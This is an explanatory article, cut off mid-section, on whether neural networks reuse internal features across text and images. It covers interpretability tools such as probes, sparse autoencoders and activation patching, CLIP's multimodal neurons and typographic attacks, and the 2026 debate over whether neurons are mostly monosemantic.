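# Whether neural networks reuse internal features across input modalities

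## What it means to reuse a feature, and how features are found

A neural network trained on one kind of data can often learn to handle another with little extra training. Researchers call a kind of input with its own raw format, such as text, images or sound, a modality. In the best-known case, developers take a language model that has processed only text, attach a component that turns pictures into vectors, and train that component until the system can describe photographs. When a language model processes the word "horse", some of its internal numbers change in a characteristic way. If it can also describe a photograph of a horse, that doesn't show whether the photograph activates the same internal parts or a separate set that produces the same answer.

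The smallest part one could mean is a neuron, a single unit of the network. For each position in the input a neuron has one number, its activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps a running vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it:

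$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The attention heads in $\text{Attn}_\ell$ move information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and its hidden units are what most researchers call a transformer's neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that because layers only add to the stream, one can split the vector at any depth into contributions from individual components. A feature is a direction in this space that represents a property or concept. For example, when the text is about horses, the vector moves some distance along the horse direction.

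A vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text, usually has three parts. In the notation of *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a vision encoder turns the image into one vector per patch, $v_1, v_2, \dots$. An adapter then maps each of these to $p_i = \text{proj}(v_i)$, a vector of the same width as the language model's word embeddings. The language model runs the same layers over a single sequence, $[p_1, p_2, \dots, e_1, e_2, \dots]$, where the $e_i$ are the embeddings of the prompt's words. A patch's vector inside the language model is called a visual token. A patch of the horse's flank and the word "horse" are therefore both represented in the same residual stream by vectors with the same number of dimensions, which can be compared number by number. Whether the comparison is meaningful depends on how "the same part" is defined.

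### Four meanings of "reuse"

At least four different claims go under the name.

- Same unit: a neuron that responds to the word also responds to the picture.
- Same direction: the concept lies along one direction in activation space, whichever modality it came from.
- Same effect: a change to that unit or direction changes the output in the same way for words and for pictures.
- Same circuit: the same small set of components does most of the work between input and answer.

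An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Take a layer with two neurons, A and B, and four inputs.

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| the word "horse" | 4 | 5 |
| the word "cow" | 4 | 1 |
| a picture of a horse | 4 | 1 |
| a picture of a cow | 4 | 5 |

Neuron A has an activation of 4 for both the word "horse" and the picture of a horse. If its activation is 0 for a teapot in either form, the same-unit claim holds. But only neuron B distinguishes horses from cows, and going from cow to horse changes the activations of A and B by (0, +4) in text and (0, −4) in pictures. A readout fitted on words would therefore label the pictured horse a cow, so the same-direction claim fails.

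Suppose we correct the table so that pictures give exactly the same activations as words, and then ask the model what sound the animal makes. With text, lowering B from 5 to 1 at the word's position changes the answer from "neigh" to "moo". With the picture, lowering B at the positions of the patches might change nothing, because the later layers rely on something else in the picture, such as a saddle, and don't use the direction even though it is present.

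Even if B flips the answer in both cases, the circuits can still differ. In text, B may get its value from a single token through one early MLP layer, while in the picture, a dozen attention heads may first have to gather ears, mane and legs from forty patches. The two circuits are the same only from B onward. Researchers measure such partial sharing with circuit overlap scores.

The list is in a convenient order, but meeting one criterion does not necessarily mean meeting the others. Much depends on how finely one divides the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, but only 234 larger components. Two circuits made of these larger components could match perfectly even if a head inside them represents a horse in text and a horse in a picture along different directions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi,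 Li and colleagues (2026) use a finer scale of six levels for claims about a feature. At the first level, a decoder can read the feature, and at the last, an account of the feature predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. They also warn that a claim at one level does not in general imply the others.

### Three training situations

The word "reuse" also suggests that something was there before. Whether that is true depends on how the model came to process images.

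In the cleanest case, the language model's weights are frozen and only the adapter is trained. Krojer and colleagues did this by showing the system images and training the adapter to raise the probability of each next word in a human-style caption, which means minimising $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{img}})$ over the caption's words. The adapter was a three-layer MLP, trained for 12,000 steps of eight examples each, or about 96,000 examples in all. Anything inside the language model that responds to a picture of a horse must therefore have existed when the model had processed only text.

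The caption loss rewards any vectors that drive the frozen model towards the right words, whether or not they resemble the vectors that text produces. The vision encoder may also have learned from language already. Of the three encoders in the experiment, CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 was trained on images alone. On a ten-point scale for caption quality, the Krojer systems with CLIP or SigLIP averaged 6.8 and those with DINOv2 averaged 4.4. An encoder without language supervision therefore works, but noticeably less well, and a result obtained with CLIP alone does not show how much of the match between picture and word comes from the encoder.

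More often, developers also fine-tune the language model on images. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) describes the now common design as a pretrained language model, a vision encoder and a light projector, and further training can change all three. A feature that responds to both modalities afterwards may be an old one, an old one that has shifted, or a new one. Telling these apart requires the earlier text-only model and is hard even then. Barez and colleagues point out that an old feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods (sparse autoencoders and their relatives, described below) cannot distinguish a rotated feature from an added one. The survey also cites work that found vision-specific features introduced by vision-language training, so one cannot assume that fine-tuning added no new features.

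Finally, some models train on both modalities from the start. Chameleon, for instance, treats pieces of images as tokens and keeps them in the same embedding table as words. Since neither modality is learned first, the sensible question is whether the two share parts, rather than whether one reuses parts from the other.

This difference also affects measurement. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) defines a direction that separates the two modalities, $v = (\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}})/\|\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}}\|$, where each $\mu$ is a mean vector. For the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, the means come directly from the embedding table. Qwen3-VL receives images as continuous vectors that are not in an embedding table, so its means come from the hidden states at each layer. In the larger Chameleon-30B, only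 a direction constructed from full input sequences had a causal effect, so a null result from the embedding table would have been misleading.

### Why directions, when there are neurons to count

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, are common in language models. The leading explanation is superposition, in which each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly, so the network can represent more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full statement of this idea and demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks.

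In the smallest case, two features fit in one dimension, as long as they are rarely on. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be either 0 or 1, and store both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $h$ is 1 when only the first feature is on and -1 when only the second is. A decoder with a ReLU (a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero) reads $f_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. It fails only when both features are on, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$. Shi and colleagues calculate that the decoder recovers a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is 99% for $p = 0.01$.

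Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was absent. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

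Under superposition, a neuron that fires for both the word "horse" and photographs of horses may take part in two unrelated features, such as "horse" in text and "brown, short-haired texture" in images. Finding that the same unit responds in both modalities would therefore be very weak evidence that the network reuses a feature. In the residual stream, "the same unit" is not even well defined, because no operation there treats one coordinate differently from another. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights, and have the same network with different units. Units are well defined in MLP layers, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

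Superposition in large networks is still a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy models to real networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are still at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds a confound from language: a neuron that seems to respond to two concepts may be responding to one word form with two senses. Another challenge from 2026 concerns neurons in CLIP.

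Researchers also disagree about how much directions improve on neurons in practice. In a small pilot with a vision model, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 random directions from a sparse autoencoder, and an automated judge rated the directions much easier to interpret. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits made of plain neurons are already sparse, and recommends exhausting neuron-based analysis first. One advantage of neurons is that they are part of the network itself, whereas a learned dictionary of directions can introduce artifacts of its own.

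### Tools that read activations

The simplest method is to run many inputs through the network, sort them by how strongly a unit responds, and look at the top of the list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, drew their examples for each feature from the 20 strongest text inputs and had a second language model rate, from 0 to 3, how well the proposed description fitted the text. To test whether the same unit responds to horses in both text and pictures, one sorts the texts and pictures separately and checks whether both lists are about horses. But a unit can respond most strongly to horses and more weakly to many other things, which the top of the list doesn't show. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, class a label that rests on selected examples as weak evidence, and ask for predictions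 on unseen inputs, including hard negatives, which for "horse" would be donkeys, zebras and empty saddles.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations $h$. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. A probe fitted on text and another fitted on images may both reach 95% accuracy and still use unrelated directions, so high accuracy on both shows only that both kinds of activation contain the information. To test for a shared direction, researchers fit a probe on text and evaluate it on images without refitting.

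A probe trained on text can fail on images even when both modalities encode the feature along the same direction, because image vectors and text vectors often occupy separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap. Suppose the probe gives horse words a score of 5 and other words a score of 1, with a threshold of 3. If every image vector sits 6 units further along the same direction, horse pictures score 11 and other pictures score 7, so the probe classifies every picture as a horse even though the difference of 4 is intact. Subtracting each modality's mean before the comparison removes the problem.

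High probe accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. The standard baseline is a control task, which assigns random labels to inputs and trains the same kind of probe on them. The relevant measure is the margin between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task. A linear probe can also score low even when the concept is present. In the one-number example above, the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of it.

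Probes need a concept that someone has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes its own. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues give the standard form. The encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry, or latent,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i),$$

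the decoder adds up the latents' directions, weighted by those strengths,

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i,$$

and training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{\text{dec}}_i\|.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises latent activity so that most latents are zero for any given input. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

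A small example has a two-dimensional space and a dictionary of three latents: "horse" with direction (0.6, 0.8), "snow" with (0.8, −0.6) and "river" with (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same directions, with a bias of −0.2 for each latent, and the decoder has no bias. The word "horse" produces $x = (3.2, 4.1)$. The dot products of $x$ with the encoder directions are 5.2 for horse, 0.1 for snow and −3.2 for river. After the bias and the ReLU, only the horse latent is active, with strength 5. The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so the loss is 0.10.

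A horse picture produces $x = (2.2, 4.6)$. The horse latent has strength 4.8 and the others are zero, so the latents are nearly the same for the picture and the word. But the reconstruction is (2.88, 3.84), and the squared error is 1.04, about twenty times what it was for the word. The dictionary has no entry for most of what is specific to the picture. The same latent in an SAE trained on text can fire for both a word and a picture even when the SAE misses much of the picture's vector. Any report of such a finding should therefore include the reconstruction error on images.

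Dictionaries used in practice are large. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was unexplained even on the data the SAEs were built for. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

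If a latent does not fire on an input, that is only weak evidence that the network isn't representing the concept. One concept can be split across several latents, and a specialised latent can fire in place of a general one, so that "animal" stays at zero whenever "horse" fires. If the word activates "animal" and the picture activates "horse", the apparent difference between modalities may only reflect how the SAE divided concepts into latents.

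The last reading tool is the logit lens. A language model multiplies the residual stream at its final layer by an output matrix $W_U$ to get a score (a logit) for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer: $\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$. Applied to the visual token for a patch of the horse, it may return "horse" among the top words. This is evidence for the same-direction claim, specifically for the direction the output layer uses to produce the word. Middle layers may hold the concept in another format, in which case the lens returns noise. Contextual lenses, like the kind Krojer and colleagues built, instead compare the vector with stored activations of words in real sentences.

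### Tools that change activations

None of the methods so far can establish the same-effect claim. For that, one has to interfere.

Ablation removes a component's activation, or replaces it with zero or its average, to measure what the model can no longer do. If ablating a direction ruins answers about horses in both text and pictures but doesn't affect answers about teapots, the model depends on that direction in both modalities. A null result is weaker evidence, because a redundant pathway may have taken over. Ablation can also test a proposed circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from a different input and checking whether the circuit alone still produces the answer. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. To support the same-circuit claim,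 a circuit found with text should also pass this test on images.

In the miniature example, one might delete the horse latent from the picture's vector by setting it to zero and feeding the SAE's reconstruction back into the model. This also discards the error, (−0.68, 0.76), so any damage might come from losing the error rather than from deleting the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error, $h' = h + D(z' - z)$, where $z$ holds the original latent strengths, $z'$ the edited ones, and the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also keeps the error fixed at its original value, so inserting the SAEs without editing any latents leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

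Steering adds a direction to an activation instead of removing one as ablation does, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the mean activation on inputs with the concept minus the mean on inputs without it. In a VLM, one can also choose where to add it. *Through the LENS* (2026) moves activations towards the centre of a cluster found among the model's activations, at image positions, text positions, or both. Choosing the position helps test whether a feature is shared across modalities. For example, one can compute the horse direction from sentences, add it only at the patches of a cow picture, and see whether the caption changes from cow to horse. But steering is brittle, and a large enough $\alpha$ can change the output for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

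Activation patching borrows real activations instead of constructing them. One runs the model on one input, stores the activations of some components $S$, runs it on another input, and pastes the stored values in. The effect is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}_S$ the stored activations and $M$ a score such as the logit of "horse" minus the logit of "cow". Across modalities, the stored activations come from a sentence and the second input is a picture. Path patching does the same for a single connection between two components, and repeated over many connections it yields a circuit.

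A patch can change a model's output and still mislead researchers about how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which the patched direction combined two components. One correlated with the concept but was not connected to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The patch transferred the signal from the first component to the second, which changed the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. This complicates the interpretation of patches from text into an image run, because the aim is to learn how the model ordinarily processes images, and the patched vector may be unlike anything an image produces.

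### Controls

With so many units, some will look cross-modal by chance. Suppose 1% of neurons pass a test for responding to horse words by chance, and 1% pass a test for horse pictures. If the two are independent, 239,616 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 24 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, pass both. In a dictionary of 34 million latents, about 3,400 would, less the share that is dead. Assuming independence understates the count, because units that fire for almost everything pass every test. Studies therefore need random units as a baseline, preferably ones that fire about as often as the units under study.

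A high score on common evaluations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is weak evidence about what a network has learned, because SAEs with almost no training, or on random networks, can score well too. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values, yet which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Lamsiyah and colleagues report similar results for SAEs on networks with randomised weights.

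The similarity between an image and its matching word has to be compared with scores for mismatched pairs. A score of 0.31 between a horse picture and the word "horse" means little if the same picture scores 0.30 with "teapot". Some mismatches should be close, like "cow", or the test may only detect that both inputs concern animals. The prompt also matters. In a language model whose positions attend only to earlier positions, an image patch that precedes the question cannot pick up the word "horse" from it. If the text comes first, attention can copy the word into the visual tokens, and a lens or probe will then detect the copied word there.

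To show that a model uses a feature, researchers need to intervene on it. If the claim concerns images, they should edit the feature at image positions, and they should also check that unrelated answers stay the same. The most useful comparison is an edit of equal size in a random direction. If the random edit changes the answer from "horse" to "cow" as often as editing the horse direction does, the horse direction had no special role in the answer.

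## Neurons in CLIP that respond to a thing and to its written name

The usual starting point for this question is *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published in the online journal Distill in March 2021. Goh, Olah and colleagues found single units in CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-caption model, that respond to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and its written name. Most of their evidence concerns whether the same unit responds to all of these, but one experiment also shows that a written label changes how CLIP classifies an object.

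### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. In the versions Goh and colleagues studied, the image encoder is a ResNet (a type of convolutional network) and the text encoder is a transformer. OpenAI trained them together on images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector, and a contrastive loss pulls an image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. In the usual form of such a loss, with $N$ pairs in a batch and $s_{ij}$ for the scaled similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, the part for images is

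$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

and a second part does the same for captions, picking the right image for each.

Suppose a batch has only two pairs, a horse and a teapot, and the horse picture has a similarity of 3 with its own caption and 1 with the teapot's. The fraction is then $e^3/(e^3 + e^1)$, or 0.88, and the picture's loss is 0.13. If training widens the gap between the two similarities from 2 to 4, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

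An image encoder that recognizes written words will match more captions correctly, because writing in a picture is often a good clue to the caption. For example, a photograph of a shop with "bakery" over the door probably has a caption about a bakery. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, although nothing in this procedure explicitly teaches the image encoder to do so.

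Goh and colleagues give a similar explanation for the abstract features they found. Language models tend to learn broad topic features, so for the two encoders' outputs to match, either the text encoder has to lose these features or the image encoder has to develop visual counterparts. They also looked at an earlier version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained with a language-modelling objective instead of the contrastive one. Its features seemed much the same, which suggests that learning from captions matters more than the choice of loss.

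### The Spider-Man neuron and its relatives

The study concentrates on a mid-sized model, RN50x4, whose image encoder is a standard ResNet-50 scaled up four times. The neurons in question are in its final convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 of them. (In a convolutional layer a neuron is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image.)

The researchers used two established methods. They searched a large dataset for the images that activate a neuron most strongly. They also used feature visualization, which starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the neuron's activation, until the image shows what the neuron responds to. In addition, they rendered English words as images and recorded which words activated each neuron most.

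Feature visualization works poorly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because the result tends to be a muddle of all of them or to show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that can be aimed at a theme, such as faces or text. They trained a linear probe on an early layer to tell images of that theme from ordinary ones, and then maximised

$$f(g(x)) + w^T\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big).$$

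Here $g$ maps the image $x$ to the early layer's activations, $f$ maps those to the neuron's activation, and $w$ holds the probe's weights. The second term favours early-layer activity that fits the theme and also raises the neuron's activation. When the theme is text, the method produces images of the words that activate the neuron.

Neuron 244, the "Spider-Man" neuron, responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the word "spider" and some other text. For comparison, the study shows a person detector from InceptionV1, an earlier image classifier. The detector responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The study modeled this comparison on a kind of neuron in the human brain that responds to one person in photographs, drawings and written form.

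Many other neurons in the layer combine pictures with words in this way.

| Neuron | Pictures | Writing in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | yellow things | "yellow", "banana", "lemon" |
| Happiness | smiles | "joy" |
| Surprise | surprised faces, even when mostly covered | "OMG!", "WTF" |
| Finance | piggy banks | a string of dollar signs |
| Regions of the world | buildings, clothing, wildlife, the region on an unlabelled map | names of countries and cities |

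"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" sorts the neurons into families, including public figures, religions, holidays, brands, art styles, seasons and fictional universes. Neurons for geographic regions make up about 4% of the layer on a conservative count and perhaps 8% on a looser one. A few typographic neurons, such as a detector for "-ing", respond to spelling alone.

Goh, the lead researcher, told Axios in *Seeing like an AI* (2021) that a majority of CLIP's neurons show evidence of responding across photographs, sketches and text. In the paper, Goh's team instead assessed how interpretable the neurons were. In a sample of 50, they judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64 to 88%), 18% polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. An interpretable neuron could respond only to pictures, so 76% isn't necessarily the share that also responds to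 words.

The most detailed selectivity figures are for a Donald Trump neuron. Goh and colleagues gathered about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelled them by hand. Above 30 standard deviations from zero, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. The neuron also responds, more weakly, to close associates such as Mike Pence, and activates negatively for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. Goh and colleagues note that this kind of plot measures precision, not recall. It shows how often strongly activating images are related to Trump, but not how often pictures of Trump leave the neuron near zero.

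Labelling the whole range of activations also revealed responses that the strongest examples alone would not have shown. An East Africa neuron responds most strongly to flags and country names, but at medium strength, which is far more common, it seems to respond mostly to people's ethnicity.

Does the neuron have the same effect whether a picture or a word has activated it? At this depth in the network, it almost has to. Goh and colleagues approximate CLIP's score for an image and a caption as

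$$\text{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^T W x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|},$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ holds the activations of the neurons in this layer, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text encoder's vector for the caption, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. A neuron's contribution to the top line is its activation times a weight that depends only on the caption. To check the approximation for emotion neurons, the authors ran CLIP on a blank image, raised the relevant neuron artificially, and confirmed that the score of the corresponding emotion word rose. The same-circuit claim is another matter. The processing that leads from letter shapes to neuron 244 could be entirely separate from the processing that leads from spider shapes until just before this layer.

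### Writing a label on an object

If the word "pizza" activates the same neurons as a picture of a pizza, writing it on something else should cause mistakes, and it does. CLIP's top answer for one photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. When the researchers overlaid the word "pizza" eight times, it became "pizza", at 83.7%. They call this a typographic attack, and OpenAI reported at the time that handwriting on a piece of paper was often enough for such an attack to work.

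To measure how often the attack works, Goh and colleagues added text to 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, using the same eight positions and the same style each time. The classifier was a linear probe on the image encoder, and an attack counted as a success if the target became the top class when it hadn't been before. Adding "trash" changed the top class to waste container in 95.4% of images, and adding "shark" changed it to great white shark in 62.2%. The success rate was 46.5% for "meow" and Siamese cat, and 36.4% for dollar signs and piggy bank. The text changed only about 7 to 8% of the pixels.

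In the last two pairs, "meow" does not spell "Siamese cat" and dollar signs don't spell anything, so the text must have its effect through some association with the class. Clutter alone would be unlikely to push so many different photographs towards one class.

The choice of classifier also affects how strong this evidence is. When CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the text encoder's vectors for the class names, a typographic error is weak evidence of sharing, because separate neurons for the word and the picture could both raise the score of the same caption. A linear probe for ImageNet gets its weights from photographs, so it would mostly ignore the word "trash" if the word activated only neurons that play no part in recognising photographs of bins. The high success rate is therefore evidence for the same-direction claim, that the word moves the network's activations in the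 direction that pictures of bins do. However, some bins in the training photographs may have had writing on them, in which case the probe could have given weight to a neuron that responds only to writing.

These rates are not typical of words in general. The researchers found some attacks by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text and the others by searching the ImageNet class names for short names that worked well.

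### Both forms arrive as pixels

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" uses "multimodal" in a narrower sense than its title suggests. The written word and the picture of a spider both enter through the image encoder as pixels. The paper explicitly defines responding to text as reading text in images. It treats a match with the text encoder as a possible further form of multimodality, but a less interesting one, since the training objective rewards it.

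The study demonstrates abstraction over visual form. This is still a substantial finding, because the letters of "spider" look nothing like a spider, and tolerance for differences in angle, lighting or drawing style could not connect the two. The link must come from training on captions, and its limits fit that explanation. OpenAI had filtered the training data to be mostly English. A "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", but the researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. It does recognise many such scripts, which activate the neurons for the corresponding regions.

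Written words in images also behave somewhat like words in a language model. If one renders a word as an image, takes the layer's activations, and subtracts the average over 10,000 rendered words, the nearest neighbours of the result tend to be related in meaning. Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both are black letters on a white background. With it, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still have a similarity of 0.52, the highest value found for any word not containing "terror". This reflects a bias that CLIP learned from its data.

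All of this happens in CLIP's image encoder. The text encoder, which receives the word "spider" as a token, has separate neurons and layers, and the two encoders' outputs are compared only at the final step. Neuron 244's behavior therefore doesn't show whether the caption "a spider" and a photograph of a spider end up along the same direction in the joint space.

### Whether a single neuron is the right unit

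CLIP has no dedicated neuron for many of the things it can recognise. It represents most of the people it can recognise by combinations of neurons. CLIP could also often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay along a direction in activation space or in some more complicated shape. A search for shared neurons would miss a concept like this even if CLIP represented the city's name and photographs of its streets identically.

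The opposite problem is that a neuron can respond to more than one concept. The neuron that responds to waste containers and to the word "trash" also responds to necklaces. Another responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues call neurons like this second one "conjoined", because the concepts overlap superficially in one form (here, spelling) and the neuron then seems to generalise outwards from each. It might well respond to both a street scene from Manila and the word "Philadelphia", which would make it look like a shared feature for two things that have little to do with each other.

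Cammarata, who co-wrote the study, has since argued that such neurons are much less arbitrary than they look. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata proposed that most neurons have one main job and that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The 2021 paper considered whether the two share a visual feature, but rejected the idea because feature visualization produced a complete cat's head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. Cammarata now says they share a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

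The V shape explains why these things go together, but not the whiskers. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a revision of 30 October, which clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. This makes the new account closer to the old one than the first reactions suggested.

Cammarata's broader evidence comes from the last layer of InceptionV1, where the original researchers could interpret almost no neurons. With architectural improvements like those in later networks, but the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of the layer's neurons easy to interpret. If so, much of the difficulty in interpreting them came from the original architecture, and superposition may not be needed to explain it.

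For language models, the main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, excerpted on the blog thezvi. The audit counts "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Counting poles favors the hypothesis more than counting neurons does, because a neuron with unrelated jobs on its two sides would count as two poles with one job each.

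Cammarata calls the process behind the offshoots recursive generalization. For example, a neuron that at first detects "iy" comes to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is similar to the 2021 idea of conjoined neurons, but Cammarata treats the chain of associations as the normal way neurons develop.

Interpretability researchers were more reserved than the wider AI community. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to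 *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

Nanda's point about definitions matters here because the figures for GPT-2 XL, an early language model, depend heavily on the measure. In 2023, OpenAI's automated method explained only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons, while Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the older figure counts neurons for which a short machine-written explanation captured more than half of the variance in activation. That test is much stricter than having one main meaning, so the two percentages can't be compared directly to measure progress.

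Later work supports a more modest version of the claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These unrelated inputs make the neuron look polysemantic, but its output is the same in both cases. Across their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

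Cammarata's argument would mainly strengthen the evidence for shared features that comes from single neurons responding to both a thing and its name. If neurons rarely combine unrelated things, a neuron that responds to both a spider and the word "spider" is less likely to do so by accident. But the neuron could still combine them for some reason other than the concept, as with the V shape or the spelling of "Philip", and almost any two inputs can seem to belong together if the description is loose enough.

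The argument would change much less for directions in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write into a stream 1,600 numbers wide, so their output directions can't all be at right angles to each other, even if each neuron has one clear meaning. Interventions are also still needed, because such a neuron may have no influence on a particular answer.

Neither audit could show whether a neuron's main function extends across modalities, because InceptionV1 takes only images and Qwen3-32B takes only text. A more direct test would describe each neuron in a vision-language model from its responses to text alone, then check how well the description predicts its responses to images.

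## Whether CLIP-type models store one concept in one direction for images and text

CLIP compares images with captions in a joint space, where each image and each caption is represented by a single vector of length 1, called its embedding. After training, the embedding of a horse photograph is more similar to that of "a photo of a horse" than to those of other captions. The two embeddings can be this similar even if they don't contain the same horse direction. In the most direct measurement so far, from June 2026, a concept's image direction and text direction overlapped far more than expected by chance but did not coincide.

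### Separate regions, correct matches

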